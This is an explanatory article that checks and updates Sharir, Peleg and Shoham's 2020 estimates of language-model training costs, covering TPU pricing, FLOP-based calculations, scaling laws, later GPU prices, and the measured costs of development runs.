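# Sharir, Peleg and Shoham's 2020 Estimates of What It Costs to Train Language Models

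## The paper and its price for one training run

*The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020) is a short paper by Or Sharir, Barak Peleg and Yoav Shoham of the Israeli company AI21 Labs. It gives dollar prices for training language models of three sizes and explains why those prices were rising even though the cost of each arithmetic step was falling. NLP, or natural language processing, is the part of computer science that deals with human language.

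The paper began when someone wrote to the AI Index, a project that collects data on the state of AI, to ask about training costs. Shoham, who had initiated the Index and was by then co-chief executive of AI21 Labs, told Synced's *AI21 Labs Asks* that he started on a quick answer and then decided the question deserved a longer one. Sharir and colleagues wrote for engineers and scientists budgeting experiments, and for outsiders trying to understand the economics of the field. They sent drafts to several people at other organisations, including Jeff Dean of Google, and noted in a footnote that these readers shared no proprietary information and might not agree with everything in the text.

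A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words, as Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *An Overview of Language Models*.

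The models in the paper are versions of BERT, which Google released in 2018. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15 percent of the tokens in each passage and trained the network to fill the gaps, going through 3.3 billion words of English Wikipedia and books about 40 times. The prices in the 2020 paper are for this long first stage, called pre-training. Adapting the finished model to a particular task, such as answering questions, costs much less. An hour on one rented machine was enough to reproduce any of the task results in *BERT*.

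Pre-training needs specialised processors, either graphics chips (GPUs) or Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Cloud providers rent both by the hour at a published list price, with discounts for some customers. The price of a run is the number of chips multiplied by the number of hours and the hourly price per chip.

### Three sizes, two prices each

| Model size | Single-run cost | Fully loaded cost (20 runs) |
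|---|---|---|
| 110 million parameters | $2,500 | $50,000 |
| 340 million parameters | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | $80,000 | $1.6 million |

Sharir and colleagues print two prices for each model, with a dash between them. The lower is the price of training the model once. The upper is the price of training it twenty times, in two configurations with ten runs each, so it is exactly twenty times the lower price in every row. Neither price indicates how far off the single-run price might be, although the dash makes the pair look like a range of uncertainty.

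All three models are of the BERT type and train on the same 15 gigabytes of Wikipedia and book text. The prices come from internal AI21 Labs data and assume a cloud service such as Google's or Amazon's at list price. Discounts, or machines that the provider may take back at short notice, can make them "somewhat lower", and owned hardware is sometimes cheaper. The paper does not give the chip, number of hours or hourly price for these runs, so readers cannot recompute the table from the paper alone. For the two smaller models, Google had published enough information to check these prices.

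### Checking the two smaller models

Devlin and colleagues pre-trained the 110-million-parameter BERT on 4 Cloud TPUs and the 340-million-parameter BERT on 16, for four days each. A Cloud TPU is a device with four chips of two cores each, as TechTarget reported in 2019. The smaller model used 16 chips for 96 hours, or 1,536 chip-hours, and the larger used 64 chips for the same time, or 6,144 chip-hours. The ratio is 1 to 4, the same as between $2,500 and $10,000.

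Google charged several hourly prices. At the launch in February 2018, a device cost $6.50 an hour, according to AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* (2018). By June 2019 the price of a second-generation device was $4.50, and Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU* page still listed that price in July 2020. That price was for a device used alone, and under the rules in Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU pricing*, customers could not combine such devices on one job. For 4 or 16 linked devices, they had to rent a slice of a Pod, Google's name for a cluster of connected TPUs. The July 2020 page lists slices of these sizes at $24 and $96 an hour, or $6 per device.

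Devlin and colleagues do not say which generation of TPU they used. Google's guide to the BERT code, headed *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), mentions devices with 64 gigabytes of memory, which fits the second generation, since the third had 128 gigabytes. The middle columns below show the BERT hardware multiplied by each of the three prices. Neither Devlin and colleagues nor Sharir and colleagues include this calculation.

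| Model size | Single-device price ($4.50) | Pod price ($6.00) | 2018 launch price ($6.50) | Sharir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | $1,728 | $2,304 | $2,496 | $2,500 |
| 340 million | $6,912 | $9,216 | $9,984 | $10,000 |

The Pod price is the right one for a job of this kind in 2020, and the paper's figures are less than 10 percent above the cost at that price. The launch price gives almost exactly the paper's figures. That may be a coincidence, or the estimate may have used an old price; "internal data" could cover either. Customers also paid for an ordinary server to drive the TPUs, but at about ten cents an hour in Google's own example, it was too small an expense to affect the comparison. The paper's $2,500 and $10,000 are sound estimates of what Google's original recipe cost at list prices.

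A researcher willing to wait could pay much less. In June 2018 Google began renting out preemptible TPUs, which it could reclaim at any moment, for 70 percent below the normal price (Saeta, 2018, *Cloud TPU now offers preemptible pricing and global availability*). The guide to the BERT code recommended pre-training the 110-million-parameter model on one such device, which took about two weeks and cost about $500. That is a fifth of $2,500, a bigger saving than "somewhat lower" suggests, though the run is not quite identical because a single device has to process the text in smaller batches. Shoham told Synced that some researchers will not wait three weeks for a thorough analysis, that some employers will not pay for one, and that the same task could cost $100,000 or $1 million.

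### Chips, devices and a fourfold error

In June 2019 the entrepreneur Elliot Turner wrote on Twitter that XLNet, a newer model that outperformed BERT, cost $245,000 to train. XLNet's developers had reported using 512 third-generation TPU chips for two and a half days, and Turner calculated the cost at $8 an hour per chip. But $8 was the hourly price of a four-chip device, so his result was four times too high. Synced's *The Staggering Cost of Training SOTA AI Models* (2019) pointed out that the correct figure was $61,440.

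The best-known academic estimates of the time contain the same mistake. A year before Sharir and colleagues, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) calculated the carbon emissions and cloud prices of several language models in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. For the 110-million-parameter BERT, they give 16 TPU chips, 96 hours and a price of $2,074 (preemptible) to $6,912 (normal). The upper figure is 16 × 96 × $4.50, but $4.50 is the hourly price of a four-chip device, not of one chip. Sixteen chips are four devices, so the corrected range is $518 to $1,728. The lower figure is now close to the $500 in Google's guide.

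The mistake also makes the two papers seem to confirm each other, because Sharir and colleagues' $2,500 falls inside the range that Strubell and colleagues printed. It falls outside the corrected range, and the higher Pod price, which Strubell and colleagues did not use, supports it. Strubell and colleagues' $6,912 is also exactly what Synced calculated for the larger BERT, which used four times as many chips.

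Another row of Strubell and colleagues' table covers Google's automated search for a better network design, which trained many candidates. They estimated that it took 32,623 hours on one TPU and cost up to $146,848. Google's later paper, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), reports that the search actually used 200 chips for 6.8 days, or 32,640 chip-hours. The hours were therefore almost exactly right, but $146,848 was too high. The search comes to about $37,000 at $4.50 an hour for four chips, or about $49,000 at the Pod price.

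Strubell and colleagues priced the same search on GPUs at up to $3.2 million. This figure had a different problem, because they had assumed that Google tested its candidates at full size, when it had used a small substitute task. Patterson and colleagues found that the resulting energy estimate was 18.7 times too high for an average organisation.

The choice of chip could matter as much as these mistakes. Strubell and colleagues also list the 110-million-parameter BERT on 64 Nvidia GPUs, at $3,751 to $12,571. They took the hardware details from an Nvidia report, which they describe only as covering "a BERT model". If that was the larger BERT, the normal GPU price of $12,571 is about a quarter above Sharir and colleagues' $10,000. If it was the smaller one, the GPU price is five times their $2,500.

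### The 1.5-billion-parameter model

The third row is harder to test. When Google wrote its guide, it had not tried to train any BERT larger than 340 million parameters, so there is no hardware record from which to calculate a price. From the second row to the third, the number of parameters also grows 4.4 times while the price grows eight times, and Sharir and colleagues do not explain the difference. The remaining test is to compare the figure with other models of 1.5 billion parameters.

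One is GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019. Strubell and colleagues report that training took 32 third-generation TPU chips a week and cost $12,902 to $43,008. This time the price is probably right, but "chips" should probably be "devices". The Register, whose report Synced cites, gave the hardware as 256 cores, or 32 devices, at $256 an hour, which comes to $43,008 for a week. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the same figures in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, and arrived at about $43,000.

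The other is Grover-Mega, a model for writing and detecting fake news from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its developers reported that two weeks of training cost $25,000 in total, at the preemptible rate of $0.30 per hour for each third-generation core. At the normal rate of $1, the same run would have cost about $83,000.

One model of this size cost about half of $80,000 at list price, and another cost almost exactly $80,000. Neither was a BERT, and they had different training text and training times, so this test is much looser than the one for the smaller models. It does suggest that $80,000 is the right order of magnitude.

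### The guess for T5

The paper's highest price for a single run is for the largest model in T5, Google's 2019 family of language models. AI21 Labs did not train this model, which has 11 billion parameters, about seven times as many as the biggest model in the table. Sharir and colleagues used what Google had released to estimate that one run cost "well above $1.3 million" at list price. They warned that the estimate had "substantial error bars" but believed it was in the right ballpark. Synced then reported the price as "climbing up to" $1.3 million, although the paper had given that figure as a minimum.

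A year later Google published the hardware. Patterson and colleagues, with Jeff Dean among them, report that the 11-billion-parameter T5 ran on 512 third-generation TPU chips for 20 days. They give energy use and emissions but no price. The price follows from Google's list, on which a 32-core slice of a third-generation Pod, equal to 16 chips, cost $32 an hour, or $2 per chip:

512 chips × 20 days × 24 hours = 245,760 chip-hours

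245,760 chip-hours × $2 = $491,520

The guess was too high. Even taking "well above $1.3 million" as $1.3 million exactly, it is 2.6 times the calculated price.

The hourly rate is the weak point in this check. T5 used 1,024 cores, but Google published a third-generation Pod price only for the 32-core slice and asked customers to request a quote for anything larger. Still, the run would have cost $1.3 million only at $5.29 per chip-hour, which is more than two and a half times the list price, and large customers seldom pay that much. The chip count looks sound. At the measured average of 310 watts per chip, plus 12 percent for cooling and other overheads, 512 chips use about 85 megawatt-hours in 20 days, close to the 86 that Patterson and colleagues report.

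Sharir and colleagues do not show how they reached their figure. Charging the device price for every chip would give $1.97 million, which is consistent with "well above $1.3 million", but they could also have overestimated the training time. The error carries over into their $10 million estimate for the whole T5 project, which includes two or three runs of the large model.

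## What drives the cost, and what was expected to restrain it

The price of a training run depends on how much arithmetic it needs and what each operation costs. Engineers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. To show that FLOPs were getting cheaper, Sharir and colleagues cite a Google report that training ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, had become 38 percent cheaper after a move from GPUs to TPUs and improvements in software. A 61 percent increase in FLOPs would cancel that saving, and the largest model in their table has almost 14 times as many parameters as the smallest. Google also reported that training had become 27 times faster. Sharir and colleagues point out that this can raise spending, because shorter runs make larger models practical.

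### Three drivers

Sharir, Peleg and Shoham name three quantities that increase the number of FLOPs: the size of the dataset, the number of parameters, and the number of tokens the model processes in training. They chart the growth of each, first for all models and then for transformers, the type of network used in BERT and GPT-2.

Dataset size and tokens processed differ because the same text can be used many times in training. BERT's 3.3 billion words, processed about 40 times, come to roughly 130 billion. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) gives FLOP counts that show the effect of longer training by itself. RoBERTa, a 2019 model of about the same size as the larger BERT, took 6.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to train for 100,000 steps and 3.2 × 10²¹ for 500,000. (A step is one update of the parameters, made after the model has processed a batch of text.) The larger BERT took 1.9 × 10²⁰, so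 the longer RoBERTa run used 17 times as much computation.

### Counting the FLOPs

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a simple approximation for transformers:

FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

In the forward pass, when the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or two FLOPs. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, or four FLOPs. Dataset size affects the cost only through the number of tokens the model processes.

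For BERT, the token count follows from the training recipe. Devlin and colleagues used batches of 256 passages, each up to 512 tokens long, for one million steps:

256 × 512 × 1,000,000 ≈ 131 billion tokens

With this count, the rule gives 8.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for the 110-million-parameter BERT and 2.7 × 10²⁰ for the 340-million-parameter one. These estimates are 35 to 40 percent higher than Clark and colleagues' counts of 6.4 × 10¹⁹ and 1.9 × 10²⁰, partly because Kaplan and colleagues exclude embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, from the parameter count. Without embeddings, the smaller BERT has about 85 million parameters and the rule gives 6.7 × 10¹⁹, close to Clark and colleagues' count. The result for the larger BERT is still a quarter too high.

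The figure of 131 billion tokens is an upper limit, because Devlin and colleagues saved time by cutting the passages to 128 tokens for the first 90 percent of the steps. If the batch stayed at 256 passages, which they do not specify, BERT processed about 43 billion tokens. The example below uses 131 billion, which agrees with their description of about 40 passes through the text.

### From FLOPs to dollars

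Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOPs into a price like this:

cost = FLOPs ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the most FLOPs a chip can perform in a second, and utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves. Multiplying by 3,600 converts FLOPs per second to FLOPs per hour.

Nvidia's V100, a typical GPU of 2020, had a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOPs per second (NVIDIA, 2019). In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) reached 30 percent of that peak on one V100 with a model of 1.2 billion parameters. Amazon charged $3.06 an hour for a V100 in Virginia in August 2020, according to *AWS EC2のGPUインスタンスの料金表(2020年8月時点)*, a Japanese user's table of Amazon's GPU prices. At 30 percent utilisation, $3.06 therefore bought 1.35 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

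| Model size | FLOPs | Chip-hours | Calculated price | Sharir and colleagues | Utilisation that would give their price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | 8.7 × 10¹⁹ | 641 | $1,960 | $2,500 | 24% |
| 340 million | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 1,981 | $6,060 | $10,000 | 18% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 8,738 | $26,740 | $80,000 | 10% |

The formula gives a lower price than the paper for every model, and the gap widens with model size. For the two smaller models, ordinary inefficiency could explain the gap. Shoeybi and colleagues worked at Nvidia and called their 30 percent utilisation a strong baseline, so most users probably did worse. The Nvidia run that Strubell and colleagues priced used 64 V100s for 79 hours, or 5,056 chip-hours. If that run trained the larger BERT on 131 billion tokens, its utilisation was only 12 percent.

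### The eightfold step to 1.5 billion parameters

By the formula, the cost rises only 4.4-fold from 340 million to 1.5 billion parameters if the token count, chip and utilisation stay the same. This does not account for the eightfold rise in cost that the paper reports, and any explanation for the difference is conjecture.

Memory limits may add to the cost. A large model can outgrow the memory of a single chip, as Shoeybi and colleagues explain. Engineers can save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again during the backward pass. This adds a second forward pass, which raises the computation from six FLOPs per parameter and token to eight. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) estimates that training GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, would take 34 days on 1,024 GPUs. Without recomputation,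 it would take 25 days at the same processing speed.

Engineers can also split a model across several chips, but the chips then lose time exchanging data. On 512 GPUs, Shoeybi and colleagues kept 76 percent of the speed per chip that they had measured on one. Together the two penalties almost close the gap:

4.4 × 8/6 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 7.7

The match is probably closer than it should be. It assumes that neither penalty applied to the 340-million-parameter model, and the 76 percent comes from an 8.3-billion-parameter model, which is harder to split efficiently than one with 1.5 billion.

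AI21 Labs may also have trained its largest model for longer. The paper does not give the number of passes through the text. Training on 1.8 times as many tokens would turn a 4.4-fold rise into an eightfold one.

### Training methods that change the count

Sharir and colleagues warn that the three drivers do not exactly determine the number of FLOPs. A BERT-type model needs fewer FLOPs than a GPT-2 model with comparable size, data and training steps. They do not explain why, but one likely cause is the end of the forward pass, where the model scores every entry in its vocabulary as a possible answer. GPT-2 does this for every token, while BERT does it only for the 15 percent that are hidden. By Kaplan and colleagues' operation counts, scoring every token would add about 27 percent to the smaller BERT's forward pass, while scoring 15 percent adds 4 percent. In the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2,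 scoring every token adds only about 5 percent, so BERT's advantage shrinks as models grow.

ELECTRA, a training method from Stanford and Google, uses more computation per step but needs fewer steps. A small network replaces some of the tokens in a passage with plausible alternatives. The main network then classifies every token as original or replaced, so it learns from all of them instead of 15 percent. In Clark and colleagues' smallest models, a million steps of ELECTRA used the same FLOPs as 1.5 million steps of BERT, and ELECTRA scored 79.9 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with BERT's 75.1. ELECTRA had already reached 77.7 after a quarter of its training. A large ELECTRA roughly matched RoBERTa with less than a quarter of the computation.

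Sharir and colleagues call this training "adversarial", meaning that one network learns to fool the other. Clark and colleagues say it is not, and the adversarial version they tried did worse.

In an appendix, Sharir and colleagues consider why costs had not risen as much in computer vision. A pixel depends mostly on its neighbours, so vision models could use convolutional networks, which look at small patches and need less computation. In language, words far apart can affect each other's meaning, so models need the more expensive transformer. Vision's central task, recognising objects, was also relatively simple, and people can easily label examples for it. Sharir and colleagues offered this explanation as the start of a discussion, since the vision experts they consulted disagreed.

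### What scaling laws added

Sharir and colleagues knew of no formula for the number of FLOPs needed to reach a given performance. They cite Kaplan and colleagues' paper, published three months earlier, as a source of useful hints. It came closer than that suggests. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as computation increases:

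loss ∝ (computation)^−0.05

The formula assumes that developers divide computation well between model size and data. Because its exponent is small, ten times the computation lowers the loss by only about 11 percent, and halving the loss would take about a million times the computation. The formula does not predict scores on particular tasks, such as answering questions, which may be why Sharir and colleagues thought it did not settle the matter.

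Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using a tenfold increase in computation to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded instead that parameters and tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each when the budget grows tenfold. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Engineers lower it gradually during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model and judged training on less data by results from partway through a run, before the rate had come down. This made training on less data look worse than it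 was.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their answer by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla took as much computation to train as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, but scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, but the best ratio varies. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, describes later research in which higher-quality text lowered it.

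If tokens increase in proportion to parameters, a model twice as large needs four times the FLOPs. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters would then have cost 19 times as much as training one with 340 million, instead of 4.4 or eight times as much. The models in the 2020 table did not follow this pattern. Even the largest processed 131 billion tokens, or 87 per parameter, though the comparison is loose because BERT reads the same text repeatedly and predicts only part of it.

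### Cheaper computing

Sharir and colleagues expected costs to keep rising, and noted that people were already discussing models with 100 billion parameters. They listed five developments that might hold costs down, "in increasing order of importance". That order has not held up well. The development ranked least important has cut the price of a FLOP several times over, while AI21 Labs, which had most faith in the one ranked most important, soon trained a far larger network itself.

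The first expected restraint was competition between cloud providers. Sharir and colleagues cited more than 65 price cuts since 2006 and falls of up to 73 percent between 2014 and 2017, figures from an Amazon blog post that they called self-interested. They expected the same for AI chips.

The price of any given chip did not fall at the big providers. Amazon's V100 still cost $3.06 an hour in June 2026, according to Holori's *AWS p3.2xlarge Price*. Google Cloud's *GPU pricing* lists the V100 at $2.48 an hour, nearly the same as the rate that Strubell and colleagues' 2019 figures imply.

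FLOPs became cheaper because new chips were much faster. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOPs per second, eight times the V100's. In mid-October 2026, renters paid $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At equal utilisation, a dollar therefore bought seven to nine times as many FLOPs as it did on a V100 at Amazon's 2020 price.

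Demand pushed GPU rental prices up in 2026. The hourly price of a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026 (The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*). SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to the popularity of Anthropic's Claude and open models, and to newly funded AI companies buying capacity. The cloud company Nebius announced its second price increase in three months, to take effect on 1 October (KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*).

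Older chips did get cheaper to rent in the wider market. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows that the median price of the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06 between October 2024 and November 2026, while that of the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45. Part of that rise may reflect faster chips being added to the index. The shortage may also be easing, as The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus.

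Cheaper FLOPs have not reduced total spending. Chips and software became more efficient, but use grew faster, as Axios reported in *AI's compute wars* in April 2026. A shortage of computing capacity, which is not among the five restraints, limited companies more directly. OpenAI dropped its Sora video model partly to free capacity, and Anthropic limited use at peak hours, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*. Even so, the two companies together expected to spend nearly $65 billion in 2026 on training and running their models.

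### More efficient networks

The second restraint was better network design, and Sharir and colleagues gave two examples. One, Reformer, reduces the computation needed for attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates tokens to one another. In ordinary attention, this computation grows with the square of the passage length. Reformer could save little on passages as short as BERT's, because by Kaplan and colleagues' formula the part that depends on length adds only about 6 percent to the computation in the smaller BERT's forward pass. The saving matters for much longer passages, which Sharir and colleagues expected.

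Their other example, ALBERT, uses the same parameters in every layer. That saves memory, but training still requires computing every layer, so the number of FLOPs falls much less than the number of parameters.

Mixture-of-experts models reduce computation by using only part of the network for each token. Hoffmann and colleagues mention two with more than a trillion parameters that needed relatively few FLOPs for their size, though the advantage seemed to shrink in very large models.

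Software improved too, but unevenly. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* records utilisation of 44 to 52 percent on Nvidia's A100, the successor to the V100. For recent Chinese models, Denain and Wu assume only 15 to 35 percent in pre-training, partly because export versions of Nvidia's chips exchange data more slowly. Better methods and cheaper chips have together steeply reduced the cost of reproducing GPT-2. Frontier developers have used such savings to train larger models.

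### Leaderboards, text and symbolic methods

Sharir and colleagues hoped that researchers would stop using computation to win leaderboards, the public rankings of test scores. Some teams had run a model thousands of times so that one lucky run would come first. Devlin and colleagues did a milder version of this in *BERT*, restarting the fine-tuning of their larger model several times on small datasets and keeping the best result. Clark and colleagues instead reported the median of ten such runs, which removes the benefit of luck. But researchers kept competing for top scores. Hoffmann and colleagues presented Chinchilla's MMLU score as a new record in 2022, and by 2026 companies were also competing for paying customers, which gives them a stronger reason to spend than a ranking does.

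The fourth restraint was the supply of useful text. Sharir and colleagues joked that models would eventually have trained on Borges' library, his imaginary collection of every possible book. Hoffmann and colleagues' results brought that limit closer, because their rule requires ten times as much text for a hundredfold increase in computation, while Kaplan and colleagues' earlier rule requires about 3.5 times as much.

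A shortage of human writing does not necessarily make training cheaper, because developers can pay for substitutes. Denain and Wu list generating synthetic data (text written by models) among AI companies' research costs. They also cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score, depends less on existing text, but Denain and Wu assume it runs at only 5 to 20 percent utilisation, which would make each FLOP more expensive than in pre-training.

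Sharir and colleagues considered the fifth restraint the most important. They believed that statistical learning would reach a limit, and that further progress would need structured knowledge and symbolic methods, which work with explicit facts and rules. Their example was AI21 Labs' own SenseBERT, a version of BERT that also learns the senses of words. They conceded that adding outside knowledge could also make networks larger.

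Developers have since connected language models to outside sources of information, but they have kept scaling the networks. In April 2026 Peter Gostev of Arena AI, quoted by Axios, wrote that any new breakthrough in capability "probably came from throwing more compute at it". AI21 Labs also scaled up, releasing Jurassic-1 in 2021. Hoffmann and colleagues list that model at 178 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, and 300 billion training tokens. By the rule of six, training it took 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, about 270 times as many as the largest model in the 2020 table. At the V100 price and utilisation used above, the run would have cost about $7 million, though newer chips would have made it cheaper.

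## Repeated runs, failed experiments and the full cost of a model

The price of one run is what a developer pays if everything works the first time. Developers train a model many times before they are satisfied with it, which adds what Sharir and colleagues call "hidden costs". Training is partly random, so two runs with identical settings produce slightly different models, and one good result may be luck. Developers also have to choose hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that they fix before training starts, usually by trying several. The number of combinations grows quickly, and five values for each of three settings make 125.

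### Twenty runs

The upper price in each of the paper's pairs covers twenty runs, ten for each of two configurations (sets of hyperparameters). Sharir and colleagues call this price "typical" but also "a somewhat modest upper bound", and they name no project that trained a model this way. The split is also odd, because ten repeats are a lot for pre-training and trying two configurations is hardly a search.

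The paper also mentions a cheaper method, which is to do most of the experiments on small models and train the large one only in the best configuration. The table takes no account of this, since the factor is 20 at every size. At the paper's own prices, twenty runs of the smallest model and one of the largest would cost:

20 × $2,500 + $80,000 = $130,000

That is a twelfth of $1.6 million. The saving depends on the large model needing the same settings as the small one, or settings that developers can predict from the small model.

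For Google's T5, Sharir and colleagues assumed a mixture of sizes. They guessed that the project may have cost $10 million, with two or three runs of the largest model and hundreds of runs of smaller ones. At their estimate of $1.3 million for a run of the largest model, the project cost about 8 times as much as one such run. The large runs would account for $2.6 million to $3.9 million, and the small ones for the remaining $6 million or so. If their estimates for the small runs were too high by the same factor as for the large ones, at least 2.6, the project cost less than $4 million, which is still about 8 times the cost of one large run.

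Developers of the largest models could not afford twenty full runs. OpenAI left a mistake in GPT-3 uncorrected because retraining the model would have cost too much, according to VentureBeat's *AI model training costs on the rise, highlighting need for new solutions*.

### How later writers quoted the prices

In their survey *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence (2022) cite the 2020 paper for the cost of BERT's "full training procedure". They put it between $50,000 and $1.6 million, depending on the size of the model, and add that most research institutions cannot afford this. The word "full" might make some readers suspect that the range covers more than one run, but Paleyes and colleagues do not mention that it covers twenty, or that training the smallest model once costs $2,500, which many institutions could afford. They then describe hyperparameter search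 as a separate expense, so a reader drawing up a budget could easily count it twice.

*Who Can Afford to Train AI*, an article in The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives $1.6 million as the estimated cost of training a model with 1.5 billion parameters, "the size of OpenAI's GPT-2". Nothing in the article suggests that this figure includes repeated runs, so a reader would conclude that training GPT-2 cost $1.6 million, about 37 times the $43,000 or so that one run cost at list price.

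The article also gives $10 million as the cost of training T5. This figure is not directly comparable with the article's other one, because it is roughly 8 times the price of a single run and the other is 20 times. The two figures suggest that a model seven times as large costs about six times as much, but the paper's single-run prices, $80,000 and "well above" $1.3 million, differ by a factor of more than 16.

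### What developers have measured

Few developers publish what they spend on experiments. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, has done so twice. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) added up the computation behind the institute's OLMo models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. They counted 813 development runs, including hyperparameter searches, tests of different data and failed attempts. These runs took 680,000 of the project's 1.65 million GPU-hours. The whole project therefore used about 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as the final training runs alone, and produced 1.5 times the carbon emissions.

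Hundreds of runs added so little because most of them were short or small. The 375 development runs of models with 7 billion parameters averaged about half a megawatt-hour each. The final run of one such model, OLMo 2 7B, used 157 megawatt-hours, about 300 times as much.

The multiple was much higher for the next generation, Olmo 3, which has models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, found that development took 82.2 percent of the 8.34 million GPU-hours, so the total was 5.6 times the GPU-hours used by the final runs. The last column below gives this multiple for each stage.

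| Stage of training | Total GPU-hours | Final runs | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300,000 | 21,000 | 14 |
| Preference optimisation | 67,000 | 2,000 | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413,000 | 115,000 | 12 |
| All stages | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 5.6 |

Mid-training uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text, supervised fine-tuning uses example answers, and preference optimisation uses pairs of better and worse answers. The stages after pre-training make up only 14 percent of the final runs but 59 percent of development, because each has its own data and settings to test. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers tried four learning rates at once for supervised fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model, running each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours.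 They merged two of the resulting models and dropped the others.

The total excludes 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip, which the institute used to generate training text. The growth since the earlier project is also larger than Morrison and colleagues suggest in the 2026 paper. They write that development had previously taken about 50 percent of all computation, which would make the earlier multiple 2. In the 2025 study, however, development emissions were about half those of the final runs, or a third of the two combined.

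The multiple was far higher for Moshi, a spoken-conversation model that the French research lab Kyutai built in nine months. Kyutai gave outside researchers its records of 3,534 training runs, along with totals for the language model on which Moshi is based. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) multiplied the length of each run by the number of GPUs and sorted the runs by purpose. The project took about 3 million GPU-hours, more than 25 times as many as the final runs.

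Design and tuning took 71 percent of the computation. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14 percent. Although 42 percent of all runs failed, Kyutai stopped most of those early. Another 11 percent went on safety analyses and ablation studies, in which researchers change or remove one part of a model to see its effect. Kyutai did most of this work after finishing the final model, so it was checking and explaining a design it had already chosen. López-Rauhut and colleagues do not list runs repeated to average out chance as a separate category, although such repeats account for a factor of ten in the 2020 paper's multiplier of 20.

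The multiple was about 6.5 for the project's language model, which was of a standard type, and about 40 for its main speech model. López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute the difference to the speech model's novelty. Developers of ordinary language models can use published scaling laws to plan small experiments, while Kyutai had to test more of its ideas at full scale. Kyutai was also a new organisation, so its records include early exploration that an established lab might have recorded under a previous project.

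These multiples measure something different from the paper's 20, because Sharir and colleagues assumed full-size runs, so that twenty runs cost twenty times as much as one. In the measured projects, runs varied so much in size that their number is a poor guide to cost. At Kyutai, 13 percent of the logged runs used 89 percent of the computation. As a rough allowance for a whole project, 20 is too high for the conventional language models measured here and too low for Moshi's speech model.

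### What companies spend

Company accounts give a broader measure of cost. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models.

| Company | R&D spending on computing | Share for final runs | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10 |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
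| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | 8 |

The two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI's spending is less certain because Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Denain and Wu's analysis, had estimated it earlier from press reports about investor documents. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research.

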